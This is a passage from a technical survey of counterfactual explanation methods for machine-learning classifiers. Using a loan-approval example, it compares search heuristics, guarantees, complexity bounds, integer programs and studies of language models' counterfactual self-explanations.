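Random sampling also takes many queries. Laugel and colleagues used 10,000 points per shell and a thickness of 0.001 for the Mashable articles. On the loan example's MAD scale, these settings would require about 1,800 shells and 18 million queries for one applicant. Thicker shells need far fewer queries but locate the boundary less precisely. If the model rejects every applicant, the search never ends, because the published algorithm has no outer limit.

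### Starting from a recorded case

If the explainer has records of past cases, the model probably puts some of them in a different class from the case being explained. Google's What-If Tool measures the distance from the case to each of these records and returns the nearest one. Other authors use the same rule as a baseline called "minimum observable".

The tool's distance divides each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation. When two cases differ in a category, it adds the probability that two randomly chosen records share a value for that feature, according to Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues' (2025) paper on the *counterfactuals* software package. A change of employment adds 0.5 if half the applicants are employees and 0.82 if 90% are. A change therefore counts as larger when most people have the same value for that feature.

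Suppose the lender has the following records. The last column uses the same distance as the loan example, L1 on the MAD scale, with a change of employment counted as 1.

| Past applicant | Income | Debt | Employment | Score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 2 | employee | 0.92 | granted | 2.6 |
| B | 55 | 3 | self-employed | 0.95 | granted | 3.0 |
| C | 45 | 6 | employee | 0.90 | granted | 3.5 |
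| D | 34 | 4 | self-employed | 0.48 | refused | 0.4 |

The What-If rule returns A, a real application that the lender received, so its combination of values is possible. But A changes all three features and lies at a distance of 2.6, while the nearest counterfactual, an employee with an income of 35, is at 1.5. Returning A also discloses one customer's record to another. Schleich and Zhang mention privacy as an unsolved problem for explanations that reveal values from a database.

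Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, keep the recorded case but try to copy as little of it as possible:

1. Find the nearest recorded case that the model puts in the desired class and whose true outcome agrees with the model.
2. List the features on which it differs from the person's case.
3. Copy each listed feature into the person's case on its own, and score the results.
4. Keep the best result. If it gets the desired decision, return it and stop. Otherwise cross that feature off the list and repeat step 3 from the new position.

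For the loan applicant, copying A's employment gives a score of 0.70, copying A's income gives 0.52, and copying A's debt gives 0.50. NICE keeps the employment change. Adding A's income then gives 0.82, and adding A's debt gives 0.80. Both combinations get the loan, and NICE returns the higher-scoring one, an employee with an income of 36 and the original debt. The five queries made after finding A reduce the distance from 2.6 to 1.6. NICE can't suggest an income of 35, because it only copies values from A, whose income is 36.

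Which change is "best" in step 4 depends on which of three rewards the user has chosen. The sparsity reward is the gain in score, as in this example. The proximity reward divides that gain by the distance added. The plausibility reward multiplies the gain by the reduction in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress the recorded cases and reconstruct them, and it makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. If a change lowers the score and also makes the case less familiar, both factors are negative and the reward is positive, an odd consequence that Brughmans and colleagues don't discuss.

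NICE always finds a counterfactual if step 1 finds a case. At worst, it copies all d features that differ between the two cases, and the result is the recorded case itself, which already receives the desired prediction. Copying takes at most d(d + 1)/2 queries, or 5,050 for 100 features.

The guarantee therefore depends on access to past cases, at least one of which must have received the desired decision. NICE also requires the actual outcomes of those cases. If A had later defaulted, the model's approval of A would have been a mistake, so NICE would skip A and use B. The resulting explanation would set the target income at 55, which is 5 more than necessary. The What-If rule would still return A.

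Restrictions on what may change weaken the guarantee further. If the applicant can't become an employee, only B is left. When Schleich and Zhang added such restrictions to the What-If rule, it found no acceptable record for 2.1% of cases in a census dataset.

### Evolving a population

Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection. They keep a population of candidate inputs and produce new ones by mutation, which changes some of a candidate's features, and crossover, which combines features from two candidates. The algorithm then selects the best candidates. As Zhou and Hu (2023) point out in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, none of these steps requires a gradient.

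CERTIFAI (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) first generates random inputs until it has a population that gets a different decision from the original input. In each generation, it selects the candidates nearest to the original, mutates some of them, swaps features between others, and discards any that now get the original decision. It stops after a fixed number of generations and returns the nearest remaining candidate. The population size is the square of the number of features, up to 30,000. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used the maximum population for 1,000 generations, or about 30 million candidates per run.

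GeCo starts from the person's own case and moves away from it one feature at a time. Schleich and Zhang reason that an explanation with many changes is of little use to anyone, so the search should try the short ones first:

1. Collect the values that each feature takes in a database, and drop those that break the user's rules.
2. Make candidates that differ from the original in one feature, with up to 20 values for each.
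3. Keep the 100 best. Approved candidates come first, nearest to furthest, and refused ones follow.
4. Mutate each candidate by changing one more feature. For crossover, group the candidates by which features they change, take the best from each group, and combine these in pairs.
5. Keep the 100 best of the old and new candidates. Stop when the top five are all approved and none of them is new. Otherwise return to step 4.

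The search ranks candidates by penalty, lowest first. An approved candidate's penalty is its distance, scaled to be at most 1. A refused candidate's penalty is its distance plus 1, plus the amount by which the model's score for it falls short of 1. The extra 1 ensures that every refused candidate ranks below every approved one.

The next table shows these steps for the loan applicant, using values from the four records above. Dividing the distances by 10 keeps them below 1. To make the example small, the search keeps only three candidates after each round and stops when the top candidate no longer changes.

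| Round | Candidate | Made by | Score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income 55 | mutation | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | employee | mutation | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | income 45 | mutation | 0.70 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 1 | income 36 | mutation | 0.52 | 0.6 | 1.54 |
| 2 | employee, income 36 | mutation of "employee" | 0.82 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | employee, debt 2 | mutation of "employee" | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
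| 2 | employee, income 55 | crossover | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

The first round finds a valid counterfactual, an income of 55. It also keeps the change to employee because its score is fairly high, although the lender would refuse it. One more mutation turns that candidate into an employee with an income of 36, which becomes the new best candidate. Crossover doesn't help here because it combines two changes that together are larger than necessary. A third round can only add more changes, so the best candidate stays the same and the search stops.

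Users write their rules in a small language called PLAF, short for plausibility and feasibility. A rule can fix a feature ("gender stays the same"), limit its direction ("age can only rise"), or link two features ("if education rises, age must rise by at least four years"). When a candidate breaks a linked rule, GeCo repairs it, for example by raising the age of a 22-year-old with a new degree to at least 26. Users can also group features such as education and income, so that GeCo only uses combinations that occur in the database. The rules can speed up the search because they leave fewer candidates to check. With all of them in place, GeCo ran 19% faster on the census data than with none.

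Schleich and Zhang compared GeCo with other methods on 5,000 refused cases from the census data and from a Taiwanese credit-card dataset. They used a single decision tree as the model because MACE, which turns the model into a logical formula, took about 30 minutes per case on a random forest. SimCF, which they adapted from a method for fooling classifiers, picks a feature at random, tries five values, keeps the best and repeats.

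| System | Features changed, credit data | Cases without an answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 1.27 | none | under 0.3 seconds |
| SimCF | 2.98 | 2.4% credit, 1.5% census | similar to GeCo |
| CERTIFAI | 3.15 | 2.1% census | 5.6 times GeCo's |
| MACE | 3.39 | none | 20 times GeCo's |
| What-If | 3.97 | 2.1% census | similar to GeCo |

GeCo's counterfactuals were also the closest on average, even compared with MACE's. MACE guarantees the smallest distance only to within a set tolerance, which is presumably why GeCo, a heuristic, could find closer counterfactuals.

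On a neural network, DiCE was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, but GeCo's counterfactuals were 4.4 times closer to the original input. They also changed only 1.8 features on average, while DiCE's changed more than five. This test used a version of DiCE that produces counterfactuals with a trained generator network, so the result doesn't apply to the determinant-based search from the previous section.

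There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Schleich and Zhang had to write their own versions of CERTIFAI and the What-If rule, and they guessed how CERTIFAI builds its first population, which strongly affects its results. GeCo's speed also depends partly on access to the model's code, which one of its two main optimisations simplifies by filling in the features that haven't changed. The two optimisations together made GeCo up to five times faster, so it would run more slowly with predictions alone.

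### Returning a set of trade-offs

GeCo ranks candidates by a single number, so someone must decide in advance how much an extra changed feature should count against a longer distance. MOC, the method introduced in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020), removes the need for that decision by keeping four measures separate: how far the prediction is from the desired range, how far the candidate is from the original case, how many features it changes, and how far it is from the nearest recorded case.

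One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For the loan applicant, we can compare three candidates on distance and number of changes. The first, an income of 50, changes one feature at a distance of 2.0. The second, an employee with an income of 35, changes two features at a distance of 1.5, so neither dominates the other. The third, an employee with a debt of 2, changes two features at a distance of 2.0, so both of the others dominate it. On these two measures, MOC would offer the first two and let the applicant choose.

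MOC builds its first population by changing features at random, favouring those with the most influence on this prediction. Each round then applies crossover and mutation, and resets a few features to their original values so that candidates don't end up differing from the original in every feature. MOC preferentially selects candidates that few others dominate, and breaks ties in favour of those that differ most from the rest, both in their four measures and in their features. The search stops after a set number of rounds or when the set of trade-offs no longer improves, and it returns every candidate that no other dominates.

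Some of the non-dominated candidates are not counterfactuals. The original application has a distance of zero and changes no features, so nothing can dominate it, even though the lender refuses it. Candidates just short of the boundary survive for similar reasons. In an example from a German credit dataset, Dandl and colleagues looked for ways to make a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months a good credit risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, but only 82 reached the required probability, although the search penalised those that didn't. All 82 shortened the loan, and most also reduced the amount.

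Dandl and colleagues tested whether MOC's evolutionary search helps by comparing it with random search, giving each method 175 rounds of 20 candidates. MOC was ahead in every round, most clearly on datasets with many features. On all ten datasets in a separate comparison, at least one MOC candidate dominated every valid counterfactual from DiCE. This second comparison favoured MOC because it used MOC's own four measures, and DiCE doesn't optimise all of them.

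Eighty-two valid answers are too many for most borrowers, and Dandl and colleagues leave open how a person should pick one. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) goes back to setting preferences in advance, but ranks the measures by priority instead of weighting them.

### When the score gives no hint

SEDC, NICE and GeCo all assume that a change toward a counterfactual also changes the model's score. Suppose another lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and approves only those who have both a guarantor and a savings account. Its model returns 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise. An applicant with neither gets 0, and changing any one fact still gives 0. Only one of the 190 possible pairs of changes gives 1.

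A greedy search keeps the best single change and builds on it, but here all 20 changes tie, so it picks one arbitrarily. Nine times out of ten, it picks a fact that doesn't matter. It keeps adding arbitrary changes until it happens to include the guarantor or the savings account, then finds the other at the next step and stops. On average it changes eight facts when two would have been enough. NICE is sure to reach an approval because it moves toward a recorded case that has both facts, but it can also pick up irrelevant changes along the way.

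GeCo works with 20 facts because it can keep all 20 single changes, and its next round of mutations tries every pair. With 200 facts, it can keep only 100 single changes. About a quarter of the time, it would discard the changes to both facts that matter and never recover. Refused candidates with equal scores rank by distance alone, so a refused pair of changes can't displace a refused single change. Every round would keep the same 100 candidates, and the stopping rule, which requires approved candidates, would never apply.

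Schleich and Zhang's experiments don't test for this. They built artificial models that approve a case only when up to 12 conditions hold together, and GeCo always found a valid counterfactual, usually close to the optimal one. But for a refused case, these models returned a score that rose steadily as the case approached the optimal answer, so the score could guide the search. On both real datasets, when Schleich and Zhang changed the distance to put more weight on the number of changes, GeCo always returned a counterfactual with a single changed feature, so none of those cases needed two changes that work only together.

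Every model that returns only a decision poses the same problem. The What-If rule and CERTIFAI are unaffected because they never use the score. They start from approved cases, which are common at the second lender because a quarter of random applicants would have both a guarantor and a savings account. This advantage shrinks as approvals become rarer. If the lender required ten particular facts, only one random applicant in 1,024 would qualify, and CERTIFAI would need about a thousand queries to find each member of its first population.

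## What does a search guarantee about the counterfactual it returns?

If a program tells the self-employed loan applicant to earn 55, anyone can confirm that the lender would accept that income. Confirming that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, and for some models nobody can do it by running queries. For the lender that requires both a guarantor and a savings account, a greedy search may return eight changes when two would be enough, and its output doesn't show that the other six are unnecessary.

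### Validity takes one query

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision, which anyone with black-box access can check with one query, whatever method produced the counterfactual. SEDC, Growing Spheres, the What-If rule, NICE and CERTIFAI return only inputs that have already received the other decision, so their results need no further check. The check is necessary for DiCE, MOC and the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues, because each can return an input that narrowly misses the desired decision.

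The query has to use the values that the person will receive. Suppose an applicant needs £50,020, the program finds £50,030, and a clerk rounds this to £50,000 in the letter. The applicant then receives an invalid counterfactual, even though the program checked a valid one.

### Language models that explain themselves

A user can ask a large language model to classify a case and then ask what would have changed its answer. The model writes a fluent counterfactual without testing whether it changes the classification, so the test is easy to skip. Several recent studies have run that test by giving the changed case back to the same model.

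*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three small prediction tasks. In one, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. No task had more than 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual for every case.

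When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the models gave a valid one in 97.14% of income cases on average. Many valid answers were useless. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals on all three tasks, but when asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36.30% because the models changed too little. Across all tasks, the models found the nearest counterfactual in 2.89% of cases without that instruction and 14.9% with it.

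Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four given candidates at least 98% of the time. Unstable decisions don't explain it either. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model wrote about the classifier as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

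Validity also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to rewrite school maths problems so that they would then give a specified answer, and most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to change a problem about the weight of a parcel so that the answer went from 16 to 25. It changed one weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. On the maths problems, the models' answers matched the target much more often when the earlier conversation was still in their context, so a fair check has to start a new conversation.

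In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of counterfactuals that changed the model's own answer ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 96.5% for one with 8 billion parameters. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gain Kalyvas and colleagues measured occurred below 8 billion.

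Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to list the decisive words before editing the text. This usually kept the edited text closer to the original. They write that it made the counterfactuals less likely to change the model's answer, but their tables show that the counterfactuals changed the answer more often than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings. The rate did fall for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

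*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, proposes a possible cause, and tests it by editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour recurs. A single query isn't enough because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

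Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, but the explanations often included specific, confidently stated counterfactuals that were wrong. Training the models to answer yes or no to "would this edit change your answer?" worked better. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the answers equally well, so the models don't seem to have used information about themselves that the other model lacked.

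*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a later paper with Mayne as first author, offers some evidence in favour of self-explanations. It found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict that model's answers to changed cases better than another model's explanation does. Self-explanations can help with prediction on average even when many of the counterfactuals in them are false. Most of the models that wrote counterfactuals in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But running the model on the changed input still takes little compute and doesn't depend on how well the model can predict itself.

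### Coverage and the meaning of a failed search

A method can achieve perfect validity by returning nothing in difficult cases. Validity figures therefore mean little without coverage, the share of cases for which the method returns an acceptable counterfactual.

Ramon and colleagues measured coverage on 13 datasets, counting only explanations of up to 30 features. SEDC explained 98.96% of cases on average for linear models and 88.49% for nonlinear ones. The second figure includes two kinds of failure. On the Facebook data, SEDC explained 70.33% of cases and LIME-C explained 92.67%, so SEDC missed counterfactuals that existed for at least 22% of users. On the Flickr data, SEDC, LIME-C and a similar method called SHAP-C each explained just under 29% of cases. The Flickr cases had about three features to remove on average, few enough for SEDC to try every combination, so most of the unexplained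 cases probably have no counterfactual of the permitted kind.

A method can guarantee coverage if it starts from a case that already has the desired decision, as the What-If rule and NICE do. Otherwise, it must be able to try every possible input. A model with 20 yes-or-no features might give the desired decision for only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a search with no other information might not find it until the last query.

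Monotone models are much easier to search. A model is monotone if each feature has a helpful direction, so that moving the feature that way never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan model is monotone because more income, less debt and a change from self-employed to employee can never hurt an application. For a refused applicant, one query with every feature at its most helpful value shows whether any counterfactual exists.

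### Minimality

A counterfactual is minimal if undoing any of its changes, alone or in combination, restores the original decision. Checking this for k changed features takes 2ᵏ − 2 queries, one for each subset of the changes except the empty set and the full set. That is 6 queries for three changes and 1,022 for ten, so the check is practical for any explanation short enough to read.

A faster test undoes one change at a time and takes only k queries, where k is the number of changes. If the model is monotone and every change went in the helpful direction, this test is sufficient, because undoing a second change can't bring back an approval that undoing the first one lost. For other models it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model approves anyone who supplies an odd number of the three possible documents, and the counterfactual for an applicant with none is to supply all three. This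 counterfactual passes the test because withdrawing any one document leads to a refusal, but the applicant would also be approved with just one document.

Growing Spheres, NICE and, for nonlinear models, SEDC don't guarantee that their results pass either test. Any of them could add a final stage that tries undoing each change, leaves it undone if the counterfactual still gets the new decision, and repeats until no single change can be undone. For k changes, this takes at most k(k + 1)/2 queries, or 55 for ten, and the result always passes the test of undoing one change at a time.

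A minimal counterfactual can still be far from the best one. If the loan applicant becomes an employee and cuts their debt to 2, the result is minimal because undoing either change would bring back the refusal. But an employee with an income of 35 is closer under L1, and an income of 50 changes only one feature. Even an income of 500 is minimal, because undoing that single change restores the refusal. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* that every counterfactual with the fewest possible changes is minimal, but a minimal one may have more changes than necessary.

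### Why queries alone cannot prove optimality

To prove that a counterfactual is optimal, a search has to rule out every closer input. If at least one feature is continuous and nothing is known about the model except its outputs, no finite number of queries can do this.

A finite number of queries can't certify that a counterfactual is the closest one. Suppose a search makes n queries and returns x′, at distance D from the original x. Infinitely many inputs lie closer to x than D, so the search has left at least one of them, z, untested. Now consider a second model that agrees with the first everywhere except at z, where it gives the desired decision. Both models give the same outputs for all n queries, so the search returns x′ for both, as long as it makes the same random choices. For the second model, x′ is not optimal, because z is closer. The queries can't distinguish the two models,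 so they can't certify x′ for the first model either.

The n queries always leave a small gap around z, and the second model could approve everything inside it. A decision tree can do this with two extra splits on income. The argument therefore holds even if we exclude models that approve one exact income and refuse its neighbours, which nobody would build.

Rounding makes the number of inputs finite but not small. If incomes come in whole pounds, proving that £50,000 is the nearest acceptable income for an applicant who earns £30,000 means testing the 19,999 incomes in between and the 19,999 immediately below £30,000. If other features can change too, there are more inputs to test.

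A known limit on how quickly the score can change, called a Lipschitz constant, allows one query to rule out a whole region. In the loan model, one unit of MAD-scaled L1 distance changes the score by at most 0.3, which is the effect of becoming an employee. The applicant is 0.4 short of the threshold, so no counterfactual can be closer than 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. The nearest one is at a distance of 1.5. But this calculation uses the model's weights, which someone with only black-box access doesn't have.

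### How many queries an exact search needs

If every feature is yes or no, a program can find an optimal counterfactual by trying every single change, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. It stops at the first counterfactual it finds, which has the fewest possible changes. With 100 features and a nearest counterfactual five changes away, the worst case is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496 queries

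The first query tests the original case, and about 95% of the queries test sets of five changes. At 1,000 queries per second, the search takes 22 hours. If the nearest counterfactual were seven changes away, the search would take 200 days.

Blanc and colleagues prove that some monotone models need far fewer queries. Their result depends on the model's sensitivity. The sensitivity at a given input is the number of features that could each change the decision if changed alone. The sensitivity S of the whole model is the largest such number at any input, and Blanc and colleagues describe it as a counterpart of the Lipschitz constant for discrete features. For the lender that requires a guarantor and a savings account, S is 2 however many facts the lender records, because an applicant who has both could lose the loan by losing either one, and no other fact affects the decision.

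Let d be the number of features and Δ the number of changes in the nearest counterfactual. Exhaustive search needs up to d^O(Δ) queries, and the algorithm of Blanc and colleagues needs

S^O(Δ) × log d

The O notation omits a constant that multiplies Δ in the exponent. The number of features now enters only through its logarithm, so the saving is large when S is much smaller than d.

Queries that change many features at once reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the lender with a sensitivity of 2 records 200 facts, and an applicant lacks the two that matter, a guarantor and a savings account. A program can start with a hypothetical applicant who has all 200 and remove them in a fixed order. Because the model is monotone, the decision changes only once, when the program removes the first of these two. Repeatedly halving the list finds that point in eight queries, and a second round finds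 the other fact. Two more queries, each about an applicant who has everything except one of these facts, prove that the lender refuses anyone who lacks either. With a few checks in between, it takes at most 22 queries to prove that this applicant needs exactly these two changes, while exhaustive search could take 20,101.

Blanc and colleagues generalise this by treating the model as a decision tree and building only the parts they need. They use certificates, which are sets of features whose values can settle the decision regardless of the other features. Having a guarantor and a savings account is a certificate for approval. An earlier algorithm finds small certificates for monotone models in few queries. The tree first tests all the features in one certificate. If the answers leave the decision open, it tests a certificate of the model with those answers fixed, and repeats this until the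 decision is settled. This takes at most 2S rounds, so each path through the tree is short when S is small.

The search starts with the path the original case follows. A counterfactual one change away must change a feature this path tests, or it would follow the same path to the same decision. For counterfactuals further away, the algorithm allows more departures from the path. If no path tests more than h features, searching with up to k departures takes at most 2(h + 1)ᵏ steps through the tree. The algorithm raises k until it finds a counterfactual, and with high probability it returns all the optimal ones. For features with more than two values, it returns the sets of features to change but not how far to change them.

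No algorithm can do much better in general. Blanc and colleagues prove a lower bound of S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries, where Ω marks a minimum rate of growth. Their proof uses a model that depends on S facts and approves anyone who has more than Δ of them. It also approves one secret combination of exactly Δ facts. An applicant with none of the facts has to find that combination, and each query can rule out only one. With S = 100 and Δ = 5, there are 75,287,520 combinations, so any search needs about 38 million queries for an even chance of success. Monotonicity helps little when the sensitivity is high.

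Their last theorem concerns local search, in which the first query is the original case and each later query differs from an earlier one in exactly one feature. SEDC and exhaustive search both work this way. Suppose the model's decision depends on only one of d facts, and the applicant has none of them. Each query can add only one fact that the search hasn't tried before, so after q queries the chance of having found the right one is at most q/d. With 1,000 facts, a local search needs at least 500 queries for an even chance of finding the one that changes the decision, whereas repeatedly halving the set of candidate facts finds it in ten.

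These savings depend on knowing that the model is monotone. A modest number of black-box queries can't prove that, because a single exception may lie among the untested inputs.

### Hardness when the code is available

Someone who has the model's code can reason about all inputs at once, so the impossibility proof no longer applies, but the computation may still take too long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to determine whether changing at most k yes-or-no features can change a model's decision.

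For a perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, an algorithm can find the fewest changes that reverse the decision. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A polynomial-time algorithm also exists for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. This algorithm works up from the leaves. At each node, it compares the branch the case follows, which requires no change, with the other branch, which requires one, and keeps whichever leads to the other decision with fewer changes in total.

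For neural networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed set of changes is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one for every network, and such an algorithm could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a graph that touch all its links. A lender could pose the same problem by listing pairs of documents and requiring at least one from each pair. A small neural network can represent this rule with one hidden unit per pair, and finding the fewest documents that satisfy it is vertex cover. The rule is monotone, so monotonicity doesn't remove this difficulty either.

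*Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers the opposite question of how many features can change without changing the decision, and finds it as hard as the counterfactual question for all three types of model.

Checking that a counterfactual is optimal can be as hard as finding it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) considers models written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. For these models, finding any valid counterfactual is NP-hard. Checking that a given counterfactual is valid takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that it is optimal is co-NP-complete, whether the measure is the number of changes or a distance. A single closer counterfactual disproves a claim of optimality, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every correct claim. These results describe the worst case, so exact solvers may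 still work well on many practical models.

### Repeatability

A method is repeatable if running it again on the same case and model gives the same counterfactual. If it isn't repeatable, two applicants with identical files could receive different advice. Ramon and colleagues note that SEDC follows the same path every time, whereas LIME-C and SHAP-C sample at random and can return different explanations. The What-If rule and NICE are repeatable as long as the records stay the same and the program breaks ties in a fixed way.

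Random restarts, Growing Spheres and genetic algorithms are repeatable only if the user fixes the seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Fixing the seed does not improve the counterfactual, and a different seed might have led to a closer one. A method that returns every optimal counterfactual avoids the problem because its result does not depend on random choices.

None of these guarantees protects against the model's owner, who can make the results of a search misleading.

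### Properties that cannot hold together

Amgoud and Cooper define nine desirable properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible, so no method can have all nine. Some of these combinations include strong validity, which is stricter than the weak validity that searches normally check. A counterfactual is weakly valid if the changed case gets a different decision from the original, and strongly valid if every other case with the new values does too, whatever its remaining features.

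For the loan applicant, "an income of 50" is only weakly valid, because the lender would refuse a self-employed person with that income and a debt of 10. If nobody owes more than 10, "an employee with an income of 50" is strongly valid. But no method can always return a strongly valid explanation that mentions only values the person doesn't already have. Suppose a charity helps people who receive exactly one of two state benefits, and it turns down someone who receives neither. Receiving either benefit alone would change the decision, but an explanation that mentions only that benefit is weakly valid, because the charity also turns down people who receive both.

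A lender that wants to send every refused applicant the same letter may also face requirements that can't all be met. The letter must suggest at least one change, and every value it suggests must be new to every reader. But for each possible income, debt and type of employment, some refused applicant may already have it, in which case there is no change the letter can suggest.

Amgoud and Cooper sort counterfactual explanations into five types according to the properties they satisfy. Explanations of one type list values that a case already has, and replacing those values with any others is guaranteed to change the decision. These explanations are short, but they don't exist for every case. Nearly all existing methods produce another type, which exists for every case if the person can change every feature. This type is only weakly valid, so even a perfect search guarantees a different decision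 only for the one changed case it returns.

The table below compares the methods on the five guarantees. "After a check" means the user has to run the changed input through the model and discard it if the decision is wrong.

| Method | Valid | Finds one if any exists | Minimal | Optimal | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, yes-or-no features | yes | yes, given enough time | yes | yes, in number of changes | yes |
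| Blanc and colleagues, monotone models | yes | with high probability | with high probability | with high probability, in number of changes | with high probability |
| MACE, using the model's code | yes | yes, given enough time | not strictly | to within a tolerance | depends on the solver |
| SEDC | yes | not within its limits | linear models only | linear models only, in number of removals | yes |
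| What-If rule | yes | if the records contain one | no | among the records only | yes, with the same records |
| NICE | yes | if the records contain a suitable case | no | no | yes, with the same records |
| Growing Spheres | yes | no | no | no | with a fixed seed |
| CERTIFAI, GeCo | yes | no | no | no | with a fixed seed |
| MOC | after a check | no | no | no | with a fixed seed |
| Wachter and colleagues, DiCE | after a check | no | no | no | with a fixed seed |
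| A language model's own statement | after a check | no | no | no | not in general |

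## How much closer are the counterfactuals that exact methods find?

Queries alone can't prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one, but a program that can read the model's weights or rules can rule out many inputs at once. For the self-employed loan applicant, the weights show that no income below 50 is enough while employment and debt stay the same, so nobody has to test the incomes in between. Exact methods automate this reasoning and return a counterfactual with a proof that no closer one exists. Researchers can also use these results to measure how close heuristic searches come to the nearest counterfactual.

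### Integer programs for linear models

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) study classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as the example lender does. They write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, which general-purpose solvers can solve.

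The user first lists the changes a person could make to each feature and gives each change a cost. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each listed change, and one more per feature for leaving it alone. It selects exactly one option per feature so that the new score reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost. Features that can't change, such as age, need no variables.

Suppose the loan applicant could raise their income by 10 or 20, cut their debt by any whole number up to 4, or become an employee. The threshold constraint is then

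0.02 × (rise in income) + 0.05 × (cut in debt) + 0.3 (if now an employee) ≥ 0.4

With the loan example's distance as the cost, the program proves that 2 is the lowest cost among the listed changes. Three combinations reach it: an income of 50, an employee with an income of 40, and an employee with a debt of 2. The program misses the true nearest counterfactual, an employee with an income of 35 at a distance of 1.5, because an income rise of 5 isn't on the list. A finer list solves the problem. Ustun and colleagues also give a version with continuous variables, but it works only for linear costs.

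The solver, CPLEX, took less than 0.1 seconds per case either to find the optimum or to prove that no listed combination works. A heuristic can't prove that none of them works.

Proven minimums also allow fair comparisons between models. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of applicants. They measured each person's required change by the largest shift in any feature's percentile. The median young adult needed a shift of 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. A poor search can't explain the difference, because each person's shift is the smallest that the model and the list of allowed changes permit.

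### Categories without enumeration

Russell also uses an integer program for linear models, but his handles features that can hold either a number or a special code, as in the FICO data. For example, "Months since most recent delinquency" has three codes for different reasons why there is no number.

Russell gives each code a yes-or-no variable and adds one more, n, for "holds a number". These must sum to 1, so the feature has exactly one status. The numerical part is

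value = F − l + u, with 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) × n and 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) × n

Here L and U are the lowest and highest values allowed, F is a fixed starting value, and l and u are the amounts by which the value moves down or up. If the feature holds a code, n is 0, so l and u must be 0 and the value stays at F. Otherwise the value can be anything from L to U. Without these constraints, a solver could switch on two codes at once or combine a code with a number of months. The published version prints L − F where F − L is needed, which would make the limit on l negative.

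The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of codes. It first allows the yes-or-no variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. For the self-employed applicant with an income of 42.5 and a debt of 4, the solution is half a change of employment, at a distance of 0.5. Half a change isn't a real counterfactual, but no real one can be closer than 0.5, because removing a restriction can't make the best answer worse. The solver then splits the problem in two. If the applicant stays self-employed, they need an income of 50, at a distance of 0.75. If they become an employee, the distance is at least 1, so an income of 50 is optimal.

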